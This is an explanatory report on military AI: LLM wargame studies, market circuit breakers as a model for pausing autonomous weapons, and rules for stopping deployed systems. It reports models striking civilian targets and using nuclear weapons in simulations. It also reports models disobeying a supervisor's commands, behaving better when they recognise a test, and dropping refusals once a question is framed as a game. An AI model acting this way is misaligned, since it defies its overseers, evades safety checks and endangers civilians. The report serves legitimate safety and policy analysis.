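The law of war prohibits attacks aimed at civilians, so researchers can measure violations without deciding how much escalation is too much. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns and could pick three actions for each country every turn from a menu of 30.

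Five actions on the menu were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall treats any of these as crossing a red line. Another five were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a power plant. These can be lawful, depending on the circumstances. He set the expected civilian deaths for each of the ten strikes at the average from three real attacks.

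| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five.

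All three models struck civilian targets much less often than random choice would have. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Random picks from the menu would include about 42 civilian strikes, 12 times as many as Llama's average. But the legal rule does not permit even a few strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals, and the best model still broke it in one simulation out of six.

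The same models can score almost perfectly on a simpler test. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models were given 322 requests for help in breaking the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and GPT-4o refused over 98 percent. Yet GPT-4o struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. It seems to recognise an illegal request when the request is made on its own, but to miss more often that the same act is illegal when it is one of 30 options in a simulated war.

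Newer models do better on legal questions, though they still make mistakes. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the cases where it applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three of the nine models also served as judges, using checklists from military lawyers, so some models helped grade their own answers.

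Small models that can run on a laptop complied only 31 to 39 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues compressed these models heavily to save memory, the figure fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. A drone or vehicle that has lost its radio link could not reach a large model in a data centre, so it might have to rely on a small one. A good score for a company's best model is therefore weak evidence of how the models used at the front would behave.

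### What has changed since the first studies

In RAND's 2020 wargame, people played every side and commanded imaginary autonomous forces. The game could therefore show how people might use such forces, but not how a real AI system would act.

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each run eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis. All five escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict, and in rare cases the crisis ended in a nuclear attack. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained on human feedback about its answers.

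*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The two groups often agreed on broad strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and they barely changed their choices when told that the players were pacifists or sociopaths. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) includes a similar comparison in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. For one opening military move, Claude and Gemini chose the same naval operation in the Taiwan Strait as the human participant, while two other models chose exercises with allies.

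The newer models give clearer reasons for their actions. The models Rivera tested escalated in ways that were hard to explain, whereas GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons when the rules made defeat certain and gave that as its reason. The tests have also improved, adding legal measures, real countries and many more runs. But their designs differ too much to show whether models have become more restrained since 2024. Companies have also released newer models than any tested here.

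### Whether the set-up produces the result

Critics can reasonably object that the results reflect the prompts and action menus researchers chose. Drinkall concedes that half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Payne's rules rewarded the more forceful side. They also gave a threat against cities its full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which made a first strike useful.

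Three research teams tested GPT-5.2, and its results depended heavily on the set-up. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions, but reached the level of a nuclear strike in every one of Payne's deadline games. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising the only nuclear-armed side in a strategy game, on the final turn, against an enemy that could not retaliate. In that game, GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 percent of the time, even when its side was already winning. None of these figures can be used to estimate what the model would advise in a real crisis.

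The objection does not explain why models differ when they receive the same prompt. Given the same list of options, Llama struck civilian targets in four times as many of Drinkall's simulations as Gemini did. Jensen and colleagues also repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, but most of the alternatives they gave resembled an option already on the list.

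Sensitivity to wording is also dangerous in itself, because officers will not all phrase a question the same way. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs in which its side was already winning, and in none of the Japanese runs. Adding a sentence that told it to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 percent. That sentence has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so someone approving the prompt would be unlikely to expect it to matter.

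Models may also treat the exercise as a game. Touchent's prompt presented it as one, so the launch figures are weaker evidence of what models would do in a real crisis. He chose this framing because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. All nine answered when the question was presented as a game, which shows that a model's refusal can disappear when someone calls the question an exercise. Military planners routinely run exercises, and what they learn ends up in real plans. Tests could also make models look safer than they are, since a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in use.

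As far as anyone knows, no armed force plans to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, as Payne and others point out. Jensen and colleagues say that they do not support using models to make nuclear decisions. The tests matter more for advice and planning. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that began in 2025 and uses language models to draft plans and orders for American commands in the Pacific and Europe. A person would still choose, but from the model's drafts. These simulations do not test how far a model's preference carries over into a commander's decision.

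### What reduced escalation

Simple instructions reduced escalation in one study. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Before each turn, they asked it to write a private note about ways to de-escalate. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and nuclear attacks fell from about six in ten games to none. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but they did so less.

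Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The score fell by 48 percent when the temperature was almost zero. A temperature that low makes a model repeat its most likely answer, so it helps only if that answer is restrained.

They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because they tested one small model, ran only ten games per change, and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals. A commander under attack may also remove an instruction that favours de-escalation. Such an instruction is still worth including in planning software as a precaution, because it is easy to add.

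AI models sometimes disobey direct orders in simulated crises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 models in simulated settings. Models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that models broke the law of war less often when they reasoned step by step. Reasoning may help models recognize rules without ensuring that they follow them.

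A language model may therefore cross a red line that exists only in its prompt, so it is safer to enforce the line outside the model. Norvia could let a language model plan its patrols without giving it any command that fires a weapon. Separate software could check every proposal from a targeting adviser and reject strikes on hospitals and schools, although Minab shows that the list of these sites has to be current. The limit also needs a margin for accidents. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 twice chose to stop short of all-out war, but accidents escalated its moves to that level.

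Tests before use should cover the whole system that officers will work with, including its prompts and the languages they use. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) offers 519 questions based on American rules for the use of force, but Drinkall's results show why a test also needs long games. The number of runs has to match the risk. To be 95 percent confident that a model crosses a line in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a single breach, and the result applies only to the scenarios they thought to include. Testers would have to repeat the runs for each new version of the model.

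There is almost no evidence on whether a human partner would help AI systems keep to limits. People commanded the machines in the RAND game, and the crisis escalated anyway. Jensen and colleagues list work with human users as a task for future research. Armed forces could test this themselves by running the same crisis with officers alone, with a model alone and with officers advised by the model. If the advised officers escalated as much as the model did alone, their approval would be adding very little restraint.

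## Circuit breakers: automatic pauses in markets and in armed forces

A hurried officer may approve a bad recommendation, and a language model may fail to follow a limit in its instructions. A measurement triggers a circuit breaker, so the pause does not depend on the officer or the model detecting the danger. American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in one day. Their experience since then is the best available evidence on how automatic pauses work.

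### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in a little over half an hour. The SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects their joint findings. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The timeline below, in New York time, combines the official account, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, with figures from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech by Berman, an SEC official.

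- **Before 2:30 p.m.** Offers to buy E-minis had dwindled from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000.
- **2:32.** A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so heavy trading by others made it sell faster.
- **2:40.** Offers to buy were down to about 15,000 contracts. The price fell by about 5 percent in the next five minutes.
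- **2:45:28.** Offers to buy had almost run out, at fewer than 1,050 contracts. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
- **2:40 to 3:00.** In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Some sold for a penny or less.
- **3:08.** The E-mini was nearly back to its price before the plunge.

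The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, had software that looked for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. If a chain was about to push the price more than six index points, roughly half a percent, outside its normal range, the software stopped all trades. During the five-second pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. The exchange then matched the waiting orders in the same kind of auction that opens each trading day, which gave buyers a chance to gather.

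A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the fund's program sold about half its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising, so the recovery did not require the fund to stop selling. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

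Individual shares had no common pause of this kind, and they fared worse. Many trading firms had their own automatic limits, and their staff could not tell whether prices were really moving so fast or their data was faulty. The firms cut back or stopped trading at different moments, and the buyers disappeared. Procter & Gamble was down 23 percent at one point and 36 percent a minute later. Berman compared the result to a stadium where many people cannot see the field because half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, though everyone could see if they all did the same thing.

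### The current American rules

After the crash, the exchanges added a pause for individual shares to the existing pause for the whole market. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, describes both.

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with its previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The SEC (2022) let the New York Stock Exchange make these rules permanent after they had run for years as a pilot.

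For each share, the exchanges set a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5 percent either way for a large company. They block any trade outside the band, which prevents trades at absurd prices. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds without moving back, they pause trading in that share for five minutes.

### Whether halts calm a market

The market-wide breaker stopped trading once in 1997 and four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index fell past the 7 percent threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its shares had completed their opening auction. On three of the four days in March, the index closed down more than 7 percent.

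The exchanges and several large trading firms studied these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. They were judging their own rule, but other research gives their conclusion some support. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that people also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. It concludes that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

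The main evidence against halts concerns the trading that precedes them. Investors who expect a halt may sell early because they will be unable to sell during it. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives other investors a stronger reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that predicts the effect and reports matching patterns in real trading. The data were E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market neared a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Chen also saw no obvious sign in March 2020 that the market had stopped working, which suggests that it might have kept working without the halts.

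The evidence is mixed on whether traders rush to act before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges found that they held back just before the 2020 halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. Four halts in ten days, all during the same panic, are too few to settle the question.

China's experience was much worse. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index moved 5 percent, and a closure for the day at 7 percent. Shares fell 5 percent on the first trading day, 4 January. When trading resumed after the halt, the index took seven minutes to reach 7 percent, as investors hurried to sell before the closure. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes the rush at one brokerage. DW reported that on 7 January the index took one minute to reach 7 percent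 after the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and admitted that the rule had amplified the volatility.

The two thresholds were too close together, and too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a Bank of Finland research institute, notes that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. It also attributes the selling partly to the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders. Researchers still dispute how much of the fall the rule caused, though *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to the right level.

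A laboratory experiment helps to explain the mixed record. In *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2019) created a small market in which people feared a future shortage of buyers and received news over time about actual conditions. Pauses could make people better off when the news was informative, but could distort their trading when it was poor. This matters for armed forces because their information is often worst in the minutes after an alarm.

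### Five choices for a military breaker

The most developed military proposal is the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton. It suggests that states measure how fast a conflict is growing, for example by the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons. If this "escalation metric" rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back their offensive actions. Sensors and intelligence would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening. The proposal gives no thresholds or times, and does not settle who would end the pause.

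Designing a circuit breaker means choosing what it measures, what threshold triggers it, what it pauses, for how long, and who may restart the system. The table compares the American market-wide rule with two invented examples: software that defends a military network by disconnecting infected computers, and a patrol of armed drones. The military figures are illustrative.

| Choice | Stock market | Automated cyber defence | Drone patrol |
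|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day | Share of the network's computers disconnected in ten minutes | Drones that fire within one minute |
| Threshold | 7, 13 or 20 percent | 2 percent | Two drones |
| What stops | All share trading | Further disconnections, and any action outside the network | Weapons, but not cameras, navigation or evasion |
| For how long | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | 15 minutes | Until someone restarts it |
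| Who restarts | The exchanges, automatically | Duty security officer, or the commander for action outside the network | Fleet headquarters |

In both military examples, a force measures what its own machines are doing. This is much easier than calculating an escalation metric in the middle of a battle, when each side has a different count of the combatants and good reasons to hide its own. It also comes closer to detecting faults, which are the real concern. A battle can be intense because both governments intend it to be, whereas a sudden burst of firing by drones on a quiet night suggests a fault. Chen makes a similar argument about markets, where a price fall alone is a poor trigger and regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds in theory that a halt based on volatility instead of the price level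 weakens the magnet effect.

The quantity that triggers a breaker also affects who has a reason to rush. Suppose a breaker grounds a force's drones once 50 of them have attacked in an hour. If 45 have attacked and the commander still has 30 targets to hit, he or she may launch all the remaining drones at once, just as Chinese investors sold before the breaker closed the market. Commanders would have less to gain from rushing if the breaker paused only the units behaving abnormally, and only briefly.

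In cyber defence, automatic protection can do more damage than an intruder. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A breaker that stopped the distribution as soon as the first few hundred machines failed to restart could have prevented most of the damage. For the military network in the table, a low threshold makes sense because 15 minutes without further disconnections is usually bearable. It may not be bearable when a computer worm is spreading fast, so the officer needs the power to restart the defence early.

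A timer alone should not turn the drones' weapons back on, because it can run out before anyone has looked at the problem. Exchanges can restart on a timer because thousands of traders are watching and an auction collects their views, but a drone patrol has no such auction. If the patrol's radio link fails during the pause, the weapons should stay locked while the drones fly home. Whether people can end the mission of a drone that has lost contact is a separate problem.

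Market circuit breakers also offer practical lessons for armed forces. Before three of the March 2020 halts, E-mini futures had already hit their overnight limit of 5 percent, while the threshold for shares was 7 percent. The Chicago exchange later raised its limit to 7 percent to match. Allies whose drones patrol together would also need matching thresholds, or part of the patrol might stop while the rest kept fighting. The MWCB Working Group also recommended a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500, because a breaker that relies on one faulty measurement may halt trading needlessly or fail to halt it when it should. Exchanges and data services rehearse the market-wide halt four times a year, including the restart, which a military force would probably be most tempted to skip.

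### A pause that resets and a response that escalates

All of these breakers depend on the problem passing once the machines slow down, which is a poor assumption if an enemy is causing it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this distinction for AI systems that escape human control. When software agents accidentally set off a runaway reaction, he recommends circuit breakers, which work automatically and which people can quickly reset. Against a system that actively resists its operators, he recommends measures that people authorise one by one, with more senior approval for harsher steps, and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

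Military forces face both kinds of problem and may not be able to tell from the first alarm which one they have. Suppose a server on Estmar's naval network begins to send out data at night. The cause could be a misconfigured backup program or a Norvian spy. The breaker cuts the server's outside connection for 15 minutes. If a technician finds that the backup program is at fault, she corrects it and reconnects the server. If she finds an intruder, reconnecting the server would let the intruder resume sending out data, so the navy would have to keep it offline and search the neighbouring machines. With approval from higher up, the navy might then isolate a whole section of the network.

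Only the opening pause in this sequence should be automatic. Gruetzemacher warns that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power supplies, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to retaliation. If Estmar's software automatically went from cutting a connection to attacking Norvian servers, the safeguard would start the escalation it was meant to prevent.

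He also wants a breaker to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if someone compromises the breaker itself. That suits a server or a drone's weapons but not a frigate's missile defence, because an enemy could disarm the ship by damaging the breaker.

### When a pause is worth its cost

The choice between pausing and acting at once depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *D* the cost of delay if the attack is real. A force that acts at once pays *F* when the alarm is false, an average of (1 − *p*)*F*. A force that pauses pays *D* when the alarm is real, an average of *pD*. Pausing is therefore better when

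(1 − *p*)*F* > *pD*, or equivalently *p* < *F* / (*F* + *D*).

Suppose a patrol drone detects what looks like a shot. If it fires back by mistake, it could start a battle, so let *F* be 100. If the shot was real and the drone waits, Norvia may lose a drone, so let *D* be 5. The drone should pause unless the chance of a real attack is above 100/105, or about 95 percent. For a frigate that detects a possible missile, let *F* be 100 for shooting down an innocent aircraft, and *D* be 400 for losing the ship and many of its crew. The frigate should pause only if the chance of a real attack is below 100/500, or 20 percent.

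As with Petrov's satellite warning, *p* depends on how rare real attacks are as well as on how accurate the sensor is. If *b* is the share of encounters that are real attacks, *s* the share of real attacks the sensor detects, and *f* the share of harmless encounters that set it off, then

*p* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical sensor that detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless encounters.

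| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Pausing is better if *D* is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, 2 attacks in 10,000 encounters | 2 | 100 | 2% | 50 × *F* |
| The same, with a tenth of the false alarms | 2 | 10 | 17% | 5 × *F* |
| Crisis, 200 attacks in 10,000 encounters | 198 | 98 | 67% | 0.5 × *F* |

Even with the much better sensor in the middle row, five out of six alarms are false. The drone should pause in all three situations, since its *D* is only a twentieth of *F*. The frigate, whose *D* is four times *F*, should pause in peacetime and fire in a crisis. A breaker with one fixed setting would be wrong for the frigate in one of those two situations.

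The condition assumes that the pause always exposes a false alarm. If it exposes only a share *r* of them, the force will still act on the rest after waiting, and pausing is better only when *r*(1 − *p*)*F* > *pD*. If jamming leaves officers able to recognise only one false alarm in 20, the limit in the table's first row falls from 50 times *F* to 2.5 times *F*, and pausing is no longer the better choice for the frigate, even in peacetime. This is the military counterpart of Magnani and Munro's finding. The value of a pause depends on what people can find out during it, for instance by checking a second sensor or calling the other side.

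### Nobody can halt both armies

These calculations assume that the rival does not react to the pause, but a rival who knows about it can take advantage of it. The comparison with markets fails here because an exchange stops every trader at the same moment, and nobody can do that to two armies, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge. If each army installs its own breaker, the result may look more like the private pauses of May 2010, when some participants stopped and others remained active.

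A simple game shows when two rivals would still both pause. Each side chooses whether to pause or continue its attacks without knowing the other's choice. Each scores 0 if both pause and loses 6 in the wider war if both continue. A side that continues while its rival pauses gains a first-mover advantage *A* but loses 5 in the fighting that follows, so it scores *A* − 5. The side that paused loses 10. If *A* is 3, the scores are as follows, with Norvia's first.

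| | Estmar pauses | Estmar continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Norvia pauses** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **Norvia continues** | −2, −10 | −6, −6 |

Mutual pausing is stable here. If Norvia expects Estmar to pause, it expects to score 0 by pausing and −2 by continuing, and Estmar faces the same choice. Mutual fighting is also stable, because a side that pauses alone scores −10, compared with −6 if it keeps fighting. The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other to pause. If *q* is the probability Norvia gives to a pause by Estmar, Norvia's average score is −10(1 − *q*) if it pauses and −2*q* − 6(1 − *q*) if it continues. Pausing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds.

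If *A* rises to 8, perhaps because one swarm can destroy the other before it can restart, continuing against a paused rival scores 3 instead of −2. Each side then does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and lose 6, although both would have preferred the mutual pause. More trust makes no difference, because even a side certain that its rival would pause would do better by continuing. In this game, mutual pausing is stable only while the advantage of moving first is smaller than the loss from the war that follows.

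The numbers are invented, and real governments do not value the outcomes of a war so precisely, but the game shows that a treaty on military circuit breakers would have to do two things. It must give each side confidence that the other's breaker works, which is hard when the breaker is secret software, and it must keep the advantage of striking a paused force small. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want international arms treaties to require the breaker in all military AI systems, and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors have months to check a state's declared stocks and confirm that the state is destroying them, but they have never had to confirm within seconds that two armies' software has stopped.

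Two navies that meet every week can rely on mutual pauses more than two that meet only once. Each can see whether the other's boats hold fire after a collision or a false alarm, and a navy that exploits a pause will not get another. This helps with accidents in peacetime, but much less at the start of a planned war, when the attacker no longer cares about the next encounter.

### Tripping the breaker on purpose

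An attacker may also trigger the pause deliberately. If Estmar knows that two Norvian drones firing within a minute will lock the whole patrol's weapons, it can send cheap decoys to provoke two of them into firing and then attack the rest. Similarly, a website that locks an account after five wrong passwords protects it from someone guessing the password, but also lets anyone lock out the owner by entering five wrong ones.

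People have also deliberately misled automatic systems in markets. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to trying to move the E-mini price by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. American authorities said his false orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the flash crash, though economists doubt that he played a large part.

An enemy who can trip the breaker will do so when delay does the most harm, so an average value of *D* is too low for the calculation. A pause can also be a sign of attack. If a patrol's breaker normally trips by accident once a month but trips three times in one evening, the duty commander should suspect that someone is triggering it deliberately.

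There are several ways to make the breaker harder to exploit, and each has a drawback. It could require two different sensors to agree, so that an enemy would have to deceive both, but it would also miss some real faults. It could pause only the drones involved and leave the others armed, but a software fault common to the whole patrol would spread further before anything stopped it. Norvia could tell Estmar that the breaker exists but keep the exact threshold secret or vary it at random. Estmar would then be less sure how to exploit the breaker, but also less able to check that it works. Under the American market-wide rule, each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. A drone patrol could similarly allow one automatic pause per night and refer any further alarm to an officer, who would have to be awake and within reach.

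### Pausing only the attack

The most promising response to both the first-mover problem and deliberate triggering is to pause only offensive action and keep defences running, as in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposal. One side can adopt such a pause without a treaty because it can still defend itself.

In the game, active defences reduce both what an attacker gains by striking a paused force and what that force loses. Suppose the first-mover advantage falls from 8 to 4 and the loss from 10 to 7. An attacker now scores −1 against a paused rival, so mutual pausing is stable again, and each side needs only to think the other is more likely than not to pause. A shorter pause has a similar effect, because an enemy can do less in a minute than in an hour.

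Brown, Gould and Hamilton concede that their circuit breaker could still favour an aggressor that takes what it wants while staying below the threshold. Altman's record of small seizures of territory suggests that states would try this. They answer that the metric should capture subtler forms of aggression and that defenders could be allowed to respond in proportion. They also accept that a defending force might suffer a short-term defeat, which they consider better than a skirmish growing into a general war. A government could reasonably agree if it stood to lose a few drones or an empty reef, but it would be much less likely to agree if it stood to lose a town.

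Permitting software to respond in proportion is also risky, because two defensive systems could keep answering each other's shots, like the patrol drones that met in fog. In computer networks, it is hard to say what counts as defence. A side that shuts down the server an intrusion came from would see this as defence, but the other side would see it as an attack, especially if the server belongs to a hospital in a third country. A workable rule would define defence by what the machine may target. A paused drone could shoot at a missile or drone that is about to strike it, but not at the ship that launched it, and a paused cyber defence could act only inside its own network. A person would have to approve anything beyond that.

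## Stopping or recalling a system already in operation

A circuit breaker pauses a system only when a measurement crosses a threshold. Commanders also need to end missions for reasons that no sensor measures, such as a ceasefire or a report that refugees have moved into the target area. They have five main ways to do this, some of which work even when an enemy is jamming the radio.

### Five means of stopping

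An operator's abort command needs a working link to the weapon and proof that the command is genuine, because an enemy who could forge one could easily stop attacks. The command takes effect within seconds, but only while the weapon can still turn away. The operator of a Switchblade, a small American drone that explodes on impact, can call off its dive until shortly before it hits. A jet's crew can divert a laser-guided bomb to an empty field by moving the laser, but in the last seconds the bomb can no longer turn far enough.

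The bomb explodes in the field, while the Switchblade is still flying and armed. A system that is only partly stopped can be especially dangerous. Before the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, for example, the launchers were on standby but the software was still in automatic mode.

A weapon can enforce limits on time and area without receiving a stop signal. It compares its clock and position with the limits its commander set, and ends the attack when it reaches one. A time limit alone is weak, because a drone that flies at 100 kilometres per hour and has 30 minutes left could attack anything within 50 kilometres. An area limit depends on accurate positioning, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals. A drone that reaches a limit is still in the air, so it also needs an instruction about where to go.

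A drone begins its lost-link behaviour when an expected signal fails to arrive, so how quickly it responds depends on how long it waits before treating the link as lost. It may then circle, land, fly home or continue its mission. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as programmed, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control. A year earlier the US Air Force had shot down one of its own Reaper drones over northern Afghanistan because the crew could not regain control and the drone was about to leave the country.

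Self-neutralisation also needs no outside signal. A timer sets off an explosive charge, or a battery runs down and leaves the weapon inert. Nobody can reverse the explosion, and a dead battery leaves explosives on the ground. Treaties have required such mechanisms for more than a century. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines allows at most one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and requires a backup that leaves at most one in 1,000 working after 120 days. No current rule on autonomous weapons sets a comparable numerical limit.

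The remaining way to stop a system is to withdraw its software or network access. The supplier or network operator has to act, but does not need to contact the weapon itself. Withdrawal can stop an online service within seconds, but software already on board a drone keeps running. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink satellite coverage over parts of Ukraine during a 2022 offensive, and that troops lost communications and surveillance drones lost their connection as a result. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called the report inaccurate.

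The White House memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as stripping vendors of the ability to disable deployed systems. A government has good reason not to let a company, or a hacker inside the company, switch off its software during a battle. But the company may also be the first to notice a dangerous fault. In 2024, CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update without asking anyone. Contracts could avoid delays in getting approval by authorising certain emergency steps in advance, such as returning to the previous version.

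### What the rules require

The main American provision is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon that cannot keep to its commander's limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". If it cannot reach its operator, it therefore has to stop. Losing contact does not by itself trigger the provision, so a weapon still within its limits may continue attacking.

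Paul Scharre, in notes on the directive for CNAS (2023), points out that the original version limited only time and the 2023 revision added the area limit. The revision also weakened the standard of proof by requiring testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way, rather than to "ensure" it. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions off and an interface that shows the system's status, which might have helped the Patriot crew.

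The Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, repeated in the directive, requires that AI systems be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO adopted a principle of governability in nearly the same words in its 2021 AI strategy and kept it in the 2024 revision. Both principles are about malfunctions. A drone that attacks the right radar an hour after a ceasefire behaves as its designers intended, so neither principle clearly requires a means of stopping it. The White House memorandum defines controllability more broadly, to include monitoring a system and taking "corrective action as needed", but does not mention deactivation.

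The draft text from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) includes limits on duration, area and number of attacks that would work without a radio link. So would the self-destruct mechanism that the draft accepts as an alternative to deactivation. But these measures are worded only as things states "should" do, and no part of the text is agreed until all of it is. The ICRC wants treaty negotiations in 2027.

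On 10 June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require systems to have methods for intervention or termination and fail-safes that let people take manual control (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

| Rule | Status | Must the weapon stop when it loses contact? |
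|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force as Pentagon policy | Only if it has passed its limits |
| Pentagon and NATO "governable" principles | In force as policy, not as law | Not stated |
| UN experts' draft | Not in force | No, but its limits still apply |
| Senate committee draft | A proposal | Not stated |
| 1907 convention on naval mines | In force as a treaty | Yes, within an hour, for unanchored contact mines |

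The directive also leaves gaps. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has used armed drones. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The duty to stop could then also cover that software, for example by making target lists expire after a set time.

### A drone group under jamming

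Suppose Norvia and Estmar are now at war. Norvia sends 20 drones to destroy air-defence radars in a valley and limits the mission to 40 minutes. After 15 minutes, Estmar jams the drones' radio link.

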